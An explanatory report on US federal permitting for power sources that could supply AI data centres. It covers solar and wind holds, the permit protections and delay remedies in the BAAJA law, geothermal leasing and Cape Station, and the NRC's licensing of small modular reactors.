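The Esmeralda 7 proposal consisted of seven neighbouring solar projects with batteries on federal land in Nevada, with a combined capacity of about 6.2 GW. At an average output of 30% of capacity, they would have generated about 1.9 GW, enough to match the annual electricity use of one or two of the largest AI data centres. The Bureau of Land Management was studying the projects together and published a draft environmental impact statement in 2024.

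In October 2025, the bureau's website listed the combined review as cancelled. The Interior Department said it had agreed with the developers to change the approach, and that each could submit its own project for review. The developers could still continue, but they lost the main advantage of a shared study, and each application would still need the secretary's approval. Because the projects had no final permits, a court had no approval to restore.

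#### What courts have done

Most of the court rulings have concerned wind power. On 8 December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the freeze on wind approvals that President Trump had ordered on his first day in office, finding that agencies had not given a reasoned explanation for it. Two weeks later, the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms along the East Coast, citing national security. By early February 2026, judges had allowed construction to resume on all five.

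Before BAAJA, developers brought such cases mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency actions that are arbitrary or unlawful. They could use it to challenge decisions to change or revoke a permit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. The offshore developers could point to a written order, a valid permit and heavy daily losses from idle ships. A solar developer whose application is still pending has a weaker case. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts compel an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but judges have usually given agencies wide discretion over their workload.

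Regional clean-energy groups have also sued over the solar and wind procedures. If they win, the court could remove the extra approvals, but the department would still have to decide on each application, and a judge would be unlikely to make that decision for it.

### BAAJA's protection for issued permits

These holds nearly prevented BAAJA from passing. Senators Whitehouse and Heinrich, the lead Democratic negotiators, paused the talks because the administration was blocking offshore wind. In *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026), the Institute for Progress asked why the party out of power would vote for a permitting deal if the president could then cancel the projects it wanted. The fourth title of Division A, "Project Certainty", eventually addressed this concern. Waxman's *The New Rules of Permitting* (2026) calls the title's key clause the most important in the bill because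 it determines whose decisions last.

That clause, in section 1401, bars agencies from revoking, suspending, reopening or materially changing a federal permit held by a non-federal developer. It also bars them from interfering with the project's construction or its operation at normal capacity. It applies to projects of every kind and covers permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026. A developer can sue over a violation in Washington, D.C., or where the project is located.

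The section's exceptions let an agency act in response to a court decision, or to prevent immediate and serious harm to people or the environment. Jaramillo (2026) writes in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent* that the original bill also allowed action in cases of fraud or violations of law. Under that version, an agency that failed to justify its action would have owed the developer 25% to 50% of the project's costs. The November amendment made additional damages harder to get by requiring proof that the agency acted in bad faith.

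#### Permits that critics fear will last for ever

Earthjustice (2026) argues that the section locks in the Trump administration's approvals, even illegal ones that nobody challenged in time. A later administration would need a court decision to undo them, and it can't sue itself to get one. The section also protects some official findings that a project needs no permit, which may have received little or no public scrutiny.

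Jaramillo gives an example involving data centres. If the Environmental Protection Agency decided that portable gas turbines were construction equipment rather than power plants, it could confirm by letter that a data-centre owner's turbines needed no air permit. A later administration could change the general rule, but section 1401 might prevent it from withdrawing the letter. The turbines could then keep running without the air-quality study that a permit requires.

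Arnold & Porter disagrees. The amendment added an exception for actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which the firm reads as allowing new rules that apply generally, such as a stricter pollution standard. It also thinks that section 1401 protects only final decisions and that undisclosed approvals are unlikely to escape court review. Earthjustice replies that the exception is so vague that nobody can predict how judges will read it. If the exception covered every action with some legal basis, it would cancel most of the section, and judges try to avoid readings that make a law pointless.

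The same exception is a problem for solar developers. If judges read it broadly, an agency that wants to stop a solar farm can probably find a law that supports its decision. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, can already suspend or end a right-of-way if the holder breaks its terms. A narrow reading would make solar permits safer, but also permits for gas plants and pipelines. Arnold & Porter's reading falls between the two. Under it, an agency could not single out one solar farm, but could perhaps adopt a general rule that few solar farms could meet, such as a minimum energy output per acre.

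A developer also cannot claim relief under section 1401 until its project has all its federal permits. If a solar farm received its right-of-way in March and was still waiting for its wetland permit in June, the government could withdraw the right-of-way and the developer would have to rely on the older law. Lava Ridge, a large wind farm in Idaho that the Interior Department approved in December 2024 and moved to cancel in August 2025, gets no relief because it lost its approval before the protected period began.

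### BAAJA's remedies for stalled applications

Section 1403, "Avoiding unreasonable delays in permitting", applies before a permit is issued. According to Earthjustice, the November amendment appears to add a court-enforceable one-year deadline for decisions on projects that need neither an environmental assessment nor an environmental impact statement. The deadline could help a solar farm on private land waiting for a wetland permit. Other parts of the act set deadlines for projects that need a longer review.

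An agency can meet a permitting deadline by refusing the permit. Section 1402, "Ensuring fairness for specific types of covered projects", is meant to address agencies that refuse or stall one kind of project. To sue, a developer must show that approvals for its type of project have fallen compared with the previous ten years and that the agency acted in bad faith. The government can respond with a lawful reason for the pattern. Camacho and colleagues put the possible compensation at 50% to 100% of construction costs, paid by taxpayers.

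The original bill compared approvals with only the previous five years. If an agency received the same number of solar applications every year and approved 80% of them from 2017 to 2024 but 10% in 2025 and 2026, its average approval rate to 2026 would be 52% over five years and 66% over ten. The longer period therefore makes the recent drop easier to prove. But if the hold lasted eight years, the ten-year average would fall to 24%, and a developer would find it hard to show that a 10% approval rate was unusual.

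Earthjustice also worries about the reverse case, in which a new administration refuses more fossil fuel projects after eight years of easy approvals and could then face claims from gas and coal developers. Heatmap News' *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) also reported a fear that a company might deliberately cause a delay to win a payout. The amendment reduced that risk by requiring a court to approve any settlement.

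Section 2213 of *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is titled "Accelerating renewable energy permitting". It belongs to a group of provisions on onshore energy leasing and permitting, mostly on federal land, so it is probably more useful to a project like Esmeralda than to a private solar farm waiting for a wildlife consultation. It also depends on the Interior Department, which imposed the hold, to carry it out.

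### What a developer can do if an agency still delays

An agency that wants to obstruct solar can still call an application incomplete, ask for another survey, or wait until the deadline and then refuse on grounds that look lawful. BAAJA makes each of these tactics riskier for the agency but doesn't prevent any of them.

Suppose a developer files a complete application in January 2027 for a wetland permit that needs no environmental assessment. If it hears nothing for a year, it can sue in January 2028. A court might take six months to order a decision, and the agency might then refuse the permit in September 2028. If the developer challenged the refusal and won in late 2029, the court would most likely send the application back to the same agency, leaving the developer without a permit almost three years after applying.

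Many solar farms can't wait that long. Those that began construction by 4 July 2026 can still earn federal tax credits, but they generally have to open by the end of the fourth calendar year after the year they started, so one that started in 2025 has until the end of 2029. During the delay, the data centre that was going to buy the power may also sign a contract with another supplier.

Compensation under section 1402 could make investors more willing to take the risk, but it would not supply a data centre with electricity. The prospect of paying compensation may help more by deterring officials from refusing projects, since refusing ten solar farms could cost the government billions of dollars. That deterrent is weaker if the money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing federal fund for paying court awards, because the agency's own budget may not suffer.

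Proving bad faith will also be difficult when officials give technical reasons for a refusal. The president's statement that his administration would not approve solar should help, as would records showing that officials refused solar projects but approved similar projects of other kinds. A developer with only one application has little to compare, so trade groups could collect records from many companies.

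Some developers will not sue. Breakthrough Journal's *Permitting Certainty Is a Bigger Problem Than Wind Farms* notes that many have several projects before the federal government and may fear that suing over one would bring retaliation against the others. It favors compensating developers who lose a permit after committing money to a project, without requiring a new court process. That would be quicker, but it would not help applicants who never received a permit.

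The Democrats who wrote the bill expect more from it than the administration has promised. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Whitehouse's goal was more renewable energy, which the president has not been keen to support. The first test will be whether the Interior Department starts deciding solar applications on the new timetable. Until it does, a developer supplying a data centre will usually be safer building on private land where the project doesn't need the department's approval.

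## Permits for geothermal power

The Interior Department has slowed solar and wind projects since 2025, but it has tried to speed up geothermal ones. A geothermal developer still needs more federal approvals than a solar developer, because it has to drill before it knows whether a site can support a power plant. Nine sections of BAAJA deal with this.

### Why so much of the resource is on federal land

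A conventional geothermal plant needs hot rock, underground water and natural cracks that let the water flow. Few places have all three. Wells bring the hot water or steam to the surface, the plant uses the heat to generate electricity, and other wells return the cooled water underground. In an enhanced geothermal system, the developer drills into hot rock that has too few cracks, fractures it with high-pressure water, and circulates water from one well to another. Most of the techniques come from shale oil and gas production.

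Data-centre companies want geothermal power because it runs day and night and needs little land. Cape Station, an enhanced geothermal project in Utah, has federal approval for up to 2 GW on about 631 acres. At six acres per megawatt, a solar farm of that capacity would need 12,000 acres and generate roughly a third as much electricity. The environmental group CATF, in *Thoughtful permitting reform can help expand next-generation geothermal* (2025), cites estimates that geothermal could meet 15% of the growth in US energy demand by 2050.

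Current geothermal contracts are small by data-centre standards. Google has arranged for the utility NV Energy to supply it with 115 MW from a plant that Fervo Energy, the developer of Cape Station, plans to build in Nevada. That is less than a tenth of what Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw.

Hot rock is closest to the surface in western states such as Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80% of the land. ClearPath's *A Clear Path for Geothermal Permitting* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of discoverable resources are on federal land. That share may fall as enhanced geothermal systems improve, because developers will be able to drill in more places, including private land.

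### Up to six reviews for one site

The Bureau of Land Management decides in a regional land-use plan which areas to open to geothermal development. Developers nominate land in those areas, and the bureau reviews it and auctions the leases. A lease does not authorise drilling. The developer needs one approval to explore, usually with surveys and narrow wells for measuring temperature, and another to drill full-size test wells. If the tests succeed, the developer designs the well field and the plant and applies to build them. A power line across federal land needs its own right-of-way.

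Each of these decisions can trigger a review under NEPA. Researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory have estimated that one site could go through as many as six reviews, and that a project takes seven to ten years to develop. Mondaq's *New Daylight for Geothermal* gives a similar range for permitting, but the laboratory's figure also includes drilling, financing and construction.

The reviews are hard to run in parallel, because a developer cannot design a plant until it has tested the wells. Four ten-month environmental assessments, done one after another, would take more than three years, and the developer may have to raise money between them. Test wells cost millions of dollars and can fail, so banks seldom lend for them. GAO's *Interest in Geothermal Development on Federal Lands Heats Up* (2026) lists uncertain drilling results and high upfront costs among the reasons developers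 used to avoid geothermal development.

Developers have become more interested in leasing land for geothermal power. According to GAO's *Geothermal Energy* (2026), they nominated about 25,800 acres for leasing in 2020 and more than a million in 2025. The Bureau of Land Management approved seven drilling permits in 2019 and 68 in 2024. Most of the recent measures to speed up permits came after that increase, so the older system could already handle far more drilling than developers had once requested.

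The same audit found avoidable delays. Some developers said the bureau had made inconsistent decisions about exploration permits. Handbooks that could settle such disagreements had been in draft since at least 2022, and the bureau had no system for tracking permits.

Leasing can also hold up a project before it starts. Federal law already required a sale at least every two years in states with pending nominations, yet California went almost 11 years without one, according to Hill Heat's *Geothermal Energy Legislation* (2025). Sales have since picked up. One parcel in New Mexico sold for a record $701 an acre in June 2026, as Wilden (2026) reports in *Record-setting geothermal bid signals rising interest in federal leases*. An October sale in Nevada raised $4.8 million for about 187,000 acres, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Geothermal lease sale on federal land in Nevada nets $4.8M*. That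 is roughly $26 an acre, low enough that a company can lease land it may never drill. Two of the Nevada parcels overlap with the site of a proposed NextEra solar farm.

### Why gas wells had an easier path

In 2005 Congress created categorical exclusions for some oil and gas wells on federal land. A company could skip a new environmental assessment if, for example, it drilled at a location where someone had drilled in the previous five years. Geothermal wells did not qualify, even though companies can drill them with the same type of rig.

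Oil and gas companies can also track their permits online, while geothermal developers face a paper-based process, according to the House Natural Resources Committee's *Gov Watchdog Finds Geothermal Developers Lack Permitting Tools* (2026). The bureau set up special offices to coordinate oil and gas permits. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee called this pilot successful when it proposed the same for geothermal.

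There was some reason for caution about geothermal, because agencies had seen far fewer geothermal wells than gas wells and a conventional geothermal project can draw on the same water that feeds a hot spring. But an exclusion for a well does not exempt the power plant, which needs its own approval. If a developer wants to drill another well in a field the bureau has already studied, it is hard to justify a stricter review for a geothermal well than for a gas well.

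The 2005 exclusions are a flawed model, though. In 2009 the GAO reported that the bureau had used them for more than a quarter of its recent oil and gas drilling permits, and that field offices had often violated the law or the bureau's guidance when using them. Congress could also have ended the unequal treatment by requiring closer review of gas wells.

### Exclusions and emergency reviews since 2024

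The bureau began to close the gap in April 2024, when it adopted two exclusions for exploration from the Forest Service and the Navy (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM adopts categorical exclusions to expedite geothermal energy permitting*). In January 2025 it added one for test wells and related work on up to 20 acres. Developers had previously needed one review for initial drilling and another to test the resource fully (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development*). Another exclusion, from April 2026, covers exploration that disturbs up to 10 acres.

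A developer may now be able to explore and test a site without an environmental assessment. The law firm Beatty Wozniak advises developers to survey the land before they apply, because a protected species or cultural site can still lead to a longer review. None of the three sets of exclusions covers a new power plant.

The emergency procedures of April 2025, which allow 14 days for an assessment, can cover geothermal power plants as well as wells. The Bureau of Land Management first applied them to three projects in Nevada proposed by Ormat, a large geothermal company. Two of these, Diamond Flat and Pinto, were for test drilling, so any electricity from them is years away. The third would expand the McGinness Hills complex, which already produces 193 MW. The expansion includes a 15 MW solar field, which received an emergency review as part of the project, although the Interior Department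 does not offer such reviews to solar farms.

### BAAJA sections 2221 to 2229

Most of BAAJA's geothermal subtitle follows earlier bills. The House passed several of them in 2026, including the *Geothermal Energy Advancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combined seven proposals. The table relies on summaries of those bills from NASEO (2026) and Canary Media's *House passes bipartisan measures to speed geothermal energy projects*. The section titles are in the Senate's substitute, but the enacted wording may differ from the earlier bills.

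| Section | Subject | What the earlier proposal would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2221 | Observation test projects | Make it easier to approve wells that test and monitor a resource |
| 2222 | Royalties | Base each plant's royalty on its own time in service, even if it shares a lease |
| 2223 | Leasing | Require lease sales every year |
| 2224 | Ombudsman and task force | Create both within the Bureau of Land Management to resolve permit problems |
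| 2225 | Wells on certain land | Drop the federal drilling permit where the surface is non-federal and the government owns less than half of the subsurface |
| 2226 | Pending lawsuits | Require decisions within 60 days of completing the required reviews, unless a court has cancelled the lease |
| 2227 | Cost recovery | Let the bureau charge developers for processing permits and inspecting sites |
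| 2228 | Gold Book | Publish a guide to geothermal permits like the one for oil and gas |
| 2229 | NEPA review | Extend the 2005 oil and gas exclusions to geothermal wells |

Section 2225 follows the most disputed of these bills, the HEATS Act. Suppose a rancher owns the surface of a site and the federal government owns 40% of the heat beneath it. The developer has needed a federal drilling permit, which can trigger a NEPA review and consultation over protected species. Under the HEATS Act, it would need only the state's permit. The House passed the bill by 231 to 186 in April 2026, with 22 Democrats in favour, according to E&E News' *House approves geothermal permitting legislation*. Its sponsor, Young Kim, a California Republican, called the federal requirements "duplicative". They are where the state does a thorough review, but few western states have a law as broad as NEPA.

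Section 2229 should help companies expanding a field more than those exploring a new one. The drilling exclusion it would extend covers areas where drilling has occurred within the past five years, according to a Congressional Research Service summary reposted by Congress Docket. The first well in an undrilled area would have to qualify in some other way.

The fees in section 2227 may save more time than the new exclusions if the bureau can keep the money and use it to hire staff. CATF and Mondaq both describe the bureau as understaffed, and a 60-day deadline does little if the bureau lacks the staff to finish the reviews that must come before the 60 days begin. The requirement for annual lease sales has a similar weakness, since the bureau missed the old two-year requirement in California. Canary Media's *New permitting reform law could boost geothermal power plants* (2026) concludes that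 BAAJA will make exploration easier but leaves big barriers in place.

### Cape Station

Much of a geothermal project's schedule depends on permits, as Fervo's project in Beaver County, Utah, shows. The project is next to FORGE, a federal research site where scientists had studied the rock for years.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fervo starts work on the site and begins drilling | Drilling |
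| October 2024 | The Interior Department approves a project of up to 2 GW | Regulatory |
| May 2026 | Fervo sells shares to the public for the first time | Finance |
| 24 September 2026 | The first unit connects to the grid | Grid connection |
| 30 September 2026 | The first unit begins commercial operation at 33 MW | Construction and testing |

Fervo started drilling 16 months before the federal approval. This was probably possible because only about 148 of the project's 631 acres are public land. Fervo got better at drilling during the federal review, and reported in early 2024 that the cost of a well at the site had fallen from $9.4 million to $4.8 million.

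Fervo delivered power 23 months after the approval. Nexithon Technologies' *Fervo Energy's Cape Station* (2026) gives 23 months as the time from groundbreaking to operation, but the dates in the paper are 39 months apart. On this timeline, drilling, finance and construction account for most of the wait. A project entirely on federal land might have lost the first 16 months, because its developer would have needed permission before drilling.

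Fervo Energy says the first unit at its Cape Station plant began commercial operation one day before its contractual deadline. EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026) reports that the unit is one of three in a first phase of about 100 MW. The other two are due by 1 January 2027, and Fervo plans another 400 MW for 2028. The company has signed contracts to sell 900 MW from the site. *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid* (Blum, 2026) connects the plant with the AI boom, but much of its output will go to ordinary utility customers. Southern California Edison agreed in 2024 to buy 320 MW.

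ClearPath argues that federal permitting is now the geothermal industry's biggest barrier, since the industry has largely dealt with its financial and technical ones. Cape Station only partly supports that view. Patel (2026) writes in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone* that the project's early results also expose technical, economic and operational problems that developers must solve before the technology can spread. One important unknown is how quickly the rock around the wells will cool.

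### Water, earthquakes and sacred springs

The best-known conflict over geothermal permits is at Dixie Meadows in Nevada, where Ormat wanted to build two 30 MW plants. The hot springs there are sacred to the Fallon Paiute-Shoshone Tribe and are the only home of the Dixie Valley toad. The Bureau of Land Management approved the project in November 2021, and the tribe and an environmental group sued. The Fish and Wildlife Service then listed the toad as endangered, which required a new consultation. Ormat cut its plan to one plant of about 12 MW, and in 2023 the bureau announced a third review.

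Hill Heat's account of a December 2025 House hearing presents Dixie Meadows as a reason for the 60-day deadline that section 2226 appears to adopt. The deadline might not have helped the project. The Bureau of Land Management (2025) told the committee that the 60 days would begin only after the project had complied with NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and historic preservation law, and that compliance included the consultation over the toad.

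The tribe's concern has a precedent at Jersey Valley, also in Nevada, where hot springs stopped flowing within a few years of a geothermal plant opening nearby. Returning the water underground does not always prevent this, because the plant can still change the pressure that pushes water to the surface. Enhanced systems should pose less risk to springs, since developers choose rock with little natural flow, but they need water to fracture the rock and to replace what leaks away. In a month-long test at FORGE in 2024, operators recovered more than 80% of the water they injected. Even a 10% loss would matter at a desert plant that circulates water for decades.

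Enhanced systems carry a greater risk of earthquakes. In 2017 a magnitude 5.5 earthquake injured more than 100 people in Pohang, South Korea, and a government commission later concluded that injections at an enhanced geothermal project had triggered it. The largest earthquake during the 2024 injections at FORGE was about magnitude 1.9, which released roughly 250,000 times less energy. Operators there sensibly watch for small tremors and reduce or stop pumping if the tremors grow, but the Pohang project also had a warning system, and its operators had not identified the fault that slipped. A good record at one site is therefore weak evidence about another, and a developer near a town should not rush the survey of local faults during a geothermal review.

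## Licences for small modular reactors

A small modular reactor could supply a data centre day and night from a small site, but it needs a federal safety licence wherever it is built. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued construction permits for three advanced reactor projects in 2026, each within two years of the application. None of the three is licensed to operate yet, and the first is unlikely to supply power before about 2030. The United States had 94 commercial reactors in March 2026, according to Fletcher (2026) in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, and none is a small modular reactor.

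### The three licensing routes

The older route, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, has two steps. The developer first submits a preliminary design and applies for a construction permit. The NRC must be satisfied that the plant can be safe and that the developer can settle the remaining technical questions later. While crews build the plant, the developer finishes the design and applies for an operating licence. This suits a new type of reactor because the design can still change, but the owner may spend billions of dollars before it knows whether the NRC will let the plant operate.

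Part 52 offers a combined licence to build and operate, but the developer needs a nearly complete design at the start. Before the plant can load fuel, the NRC checks that it has passed an agreed list of inspections and tests. A developer can settle some questions before applying for the licence by getting the site approved and the design certified, although certification alone does not permit construction.

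Both sets of rules largely suit big reactors cooled by ordinary water, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies with gas-cooled or sodium-cooled designs often had to ask for exemptions. Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, sets safety goals for any type of reactor and lets the developer use risk analysis to show how it will meet them. It is optional (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). Congress ordered the rule in 2019 and gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write it (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The NRC expects it to reduce duplicate reviews, but all three projects approved in 2026 had applied before it existed.

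### The reviews, the hearing and the fees

In the safety review, the applicant analyses what would happen if, for example, a pump failed or the site flooded. NRC engineers question the applicant, check important calculations and publish a safety evaluation. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, usually gives its own opinion.

Other NRC staff carry out the environmental review under NEPA. The NRC has normally written a full environmental impact statement for a power reactor, but it wrote a shorter assessment for Hermes 2, a demonstration plant in Tennessee next to a site the NRC had recently studied. The deadlines that Congress set in 2023 also apply to these reviews, according to the NRC's *NEPA Amendments/ADVANCE Act*.

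People whose interests the plant would affect can then challenge the application before a panel of administrative judges. Until BAAJA, the law required a hearing on a construction permit, an early site permit or a combined licence even if nobody objected (American Nuclear Society, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*). In these uncontested hearings, the commissioners questioned the applicant and their own staff.

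The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time. The standard rate was $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025, and developers of advanced reactors have paid $148 for much of the work since October 2025. A review that took 40,000 hours would cost $12.7 million at the standard rate and $5.9 million at the lower one. Either sum is small compared with the cost of a plant, but a start-up has to raise the money years before it has anything to sell.

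Fletcher reports that reviews of new reactors could take five years in the past. Some applications failed. In January 2022, the NRC refused a combined licence to Oklo, a California reactor company that had applied almost two years earlier, because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and its safety systems.

### NuScale's approved design and cancelled project

NuScale, an Oregon company, applied at the end of 2016 to certify its design for a 50 MW reactor cooled by ordinary water. The NRC finished its safety review in August 2020, about 42 months after accepting the application, and published the certification in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application. Much of that money paid for design, testing and documentation rather than NRC fees. Only part of the sum is a cost of regulation, because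 a careful buyer would have wanted some of the same work.

By 2023 NuScale was selling a 77 MW version, which needed a new approval. The NRC accepted the application in July 2023 and approved the design 22 months later, in May 2025. The review took about half as long as the first safety review, partly because engineers could reuse much of the earlier analysis.

NuScale's first customer was a group of public utilities in Utah and nearby states. They planned to build six of the larger reactors, 462 MW in total, at Idaho National Laboratory. The estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The target electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after a federal subsidy worth around $30. When NuScale and the utilities cancelled the project in November 2023, local utilities had signed up for only 116 MW, about a quarter of the output.

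The project lost its customers because of the price, and the NRC had not refused it anything. The project might have had a better chance if the first review had ended sooner, because steel prices and interest rates rose sharply after 2020.

### Changes since 2024

President Biden signed the *ADVANCE Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) in July 2024. It lowered the fees for advanced reactors and gave the NRC more freedom in hiring. If a developer wants to build an already approved design at or beside an existing nuclear site, the act requires the NRC to decide on the combined licence within 25 months.

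President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. The order also required what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes as a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with proposed rules due by February 2026 and final rules by November 2026. The NRC missed the February deadline for many of the rules. It proposed eight in July and August 2026 alone, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, and had still not quite finished in early September.

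| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act | In force since July 2024, with lower fees since October 2025 |
| 18-month deadline for decisions | In force as a presidential order, and the NRC plans its reviews around it |
| Part 53 | In force since 29 April 2026, optional |
| New NRC exemptions from detailed NEPA review | Final rule issued in March 2026 |
| Reuse of safety data from Energy and Defense Department reactors | Final rule announced in October 2026, taking effect 30 days after publication |
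| Wider overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed in July 2026 |
| BAAJA Title V | Law since 3 December 2026 |

The NRC's proposed wider overhaul of reactor licensing alone runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). A developer preparing an application now has to guess which proposed rules the NRC will adopt. Harrell (2026) told a House committee in June that regulatory certainty drives construction, and that the NRC had dozens of rulemakings under way. So many simultaneous changes make the rules less certain, at least in the short term.

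### Reviews completed in 2026

| Project | Reactor | Planned review | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | One sodium-cooled reactor, 345 MW | 27 months to the safety evaluation | About 18 months, then three more to the permit in March |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | One water-cooled reactor, 300 MW | 18 months to the permit | 14 months, ending in September |
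| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | Four gas-cooled reactors, 320 MW in total | 18 months to the permit | About 18 months, ending on 9 November |

These times start when the NRC accepts an application, so they leave out earlier work. This shortens Clinch River's time the most. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, already had an early site permit from 2019, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The NRC had taken more than three years to review the application for that permit. The 14 months are therefore a poor guide for a developer starting at a new site.

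Long Mott is a better test, because it was the NRC's first approval of several advanced reactors in one plant and its first of a pebble-bed core, which holds its fuel in thousands of balls. Dow's subsidiary applied in March 2025, about 19 months before the permit. X-energy's chief executive credited the early result partly to the NRC's efficiency and partly to reforms that Congress had passed over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). If he is right, the executive order was only partly responsible. Kemmerer's review was also well advanced before May 2025.

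X-energy also expects the reactor's fuel to justify an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with ten miles for a conventional plant, because the coating on each fuel particle is meant to hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. A smaller zone would make it much easier to put a reactor near a data centre and its workers.

### What remains after the permit

A construction permit does not let the owner load fuel. Dow has not yet decided to build the Long Mott plant. It still has to finish the design and get its board to approve the spending. World Nuclear News reports that Dow is expected to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, start construction later this decade and open the plant early in the next. On that schedule, the plant would start producing electricity at least three years after the permit was granted, and possibly five or more. It will supply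 electricity and steam to Dow's chemical works rather than to a data centre (Joule Post, *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant*, 2026).

The operating licence requires a second safety review, covering the final design, and opponents can ask for another hearing. If engineers change the design during construction, the owner may need further NRC approval. TerraPower reduced this risk at Kemmerer by separating the reactor from the turbines and heat storage. This separation also let it start work on the non-nuclear part in June 2024, almost two years before it received its construction permit. It aims to finish the plant around 2030.

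### BAAJA's nuclear provisions

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance favours advanced reactors. Its *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* matches three of Title V's four sections to bills that a House committee had approved unanimously in September.

Section 1501 changes licensing hearings. Under the earlier bill, the NRC could give 30 days' notice and then issue an uncontested permit or licence without a hearing. If someone requested a hearing, the NRC would use informal procedures. The change would also apply to applications already under review, according to Congress.wiki's *Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act*. People with an affected interest would keep their right to object, according to a House summary posted by Hill Heat (2026).

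In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the bill's sponsors said uncontested hearings greatly inflated fees and delayed approvals. The 2026 reviews suggest that skipping the hearings would save a modest amount of time. At Clinch River, the NRC finished its safety evaluation in June, held the hearing in August and issued the permit in late September, so skipping the hearing could have saved three months at most. At Long Mott, the NRC issued the permit only ten days after the safety evaluation. It had already simplified the hearing procedure in 2024. Ending the hearings also removes an occasion when commissioners had to question their staff's work in public, even if no local group could afford a lawyer.

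Section 1502 concerns uranium enrichment plants. The House bill behind it would let a company start building one before it has an NRC licence. Section 1503, "Applicability of deadlines to certain nuclear facilities", has no counterpart among the House bills the alliance lists. Section 1504 concerns pay. The House version would let the NRC's chair pay senior career executives up to 10% above the usual federal maximum, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026). On the 2025 scale, that would raise the limit from about $226,000 to $248,000.

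The House committee had approved six nuclear bills, but Congress left two of them out of BAAJA. One would have let the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards decline to review applications that raised no new issues. The other concerned plants that reprocess spent fuel.

### The Energy Department's route for test reactors

The Energy Department can authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. It has long done this for research reactors at its own laboratories. Executive Order 14301, also from May 2025, directed it to do the same for private companies' test reactors elsewhere, and set a target of at least three reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025.

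Criticality is a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which a reactor can achieve while producing almost no heat. Valar Atomics, one of the ten companies, announced a low-power criticality test in November 2025, using equipment run by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Such tests help engineers check their calculations of how a core behaves, but a data centre needs a plant that can run at full power for months.

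The law limits this route, because a demonstration reactor generally needs an NRC licence if it supplies a utility's grid or if its purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use. The Energy Department treats the pilot reactors as research, but critics say start-ups build them to show customers that the design works. Another order from May 2025 could make the route more useful for data centres, because it directed the department to use reactors to power AI facilities at its own sites.

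In February 2026 the department created a categorical exclusion from detailed NEPA review for building and operating advanced reactors that it authorises, provided the design and the plans for fuel and waste meet certain safety conditions. The exclusion doesn't apply to plants the NRC licenses. A full review may be unnecessary for a small test reactor at a well-studied laboratory, but the exclusion can also cover a new type of reactor at a site with no nuclear history, where local people would learn much less about the project without a full review.

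NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had also rewritten its internal safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies before the public saw them. Section 2261 of BAAJA addresses this secrecy by requiring public announcements of certain department actions on nuclear facilities. The House bill on which it is based would make the department disclose its decisions to authorise reactors, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing* (2026).

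A company that has tested a reactor this way can now use the results in an NRC application. The rule announced in October still requires the company to show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements and to identify any differences in design, site or hazards. Reusing the results could save considerable work if the two plants are nearly identical, but much of the test data may not apply if the commercial plant is ten times larger.

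### The NRC's independence and staffing

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Critics say the Trump administration has weakened that separation. In February 2025 the president ordered independent agencies to send important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a public reason. The following month, Politico reported that an official from the president's cost-cutting team had told the NRC to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested.

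House Democrats backed most of the nuclear bills in July 2026 but warned that their support depended on protecting the NRC's independence, according to Daily Energy Insider. That independence matters to developers because a reactor runs for 60 years or more, and a community that believes politicians approved it for convenience is more likely to fight the operating licence.

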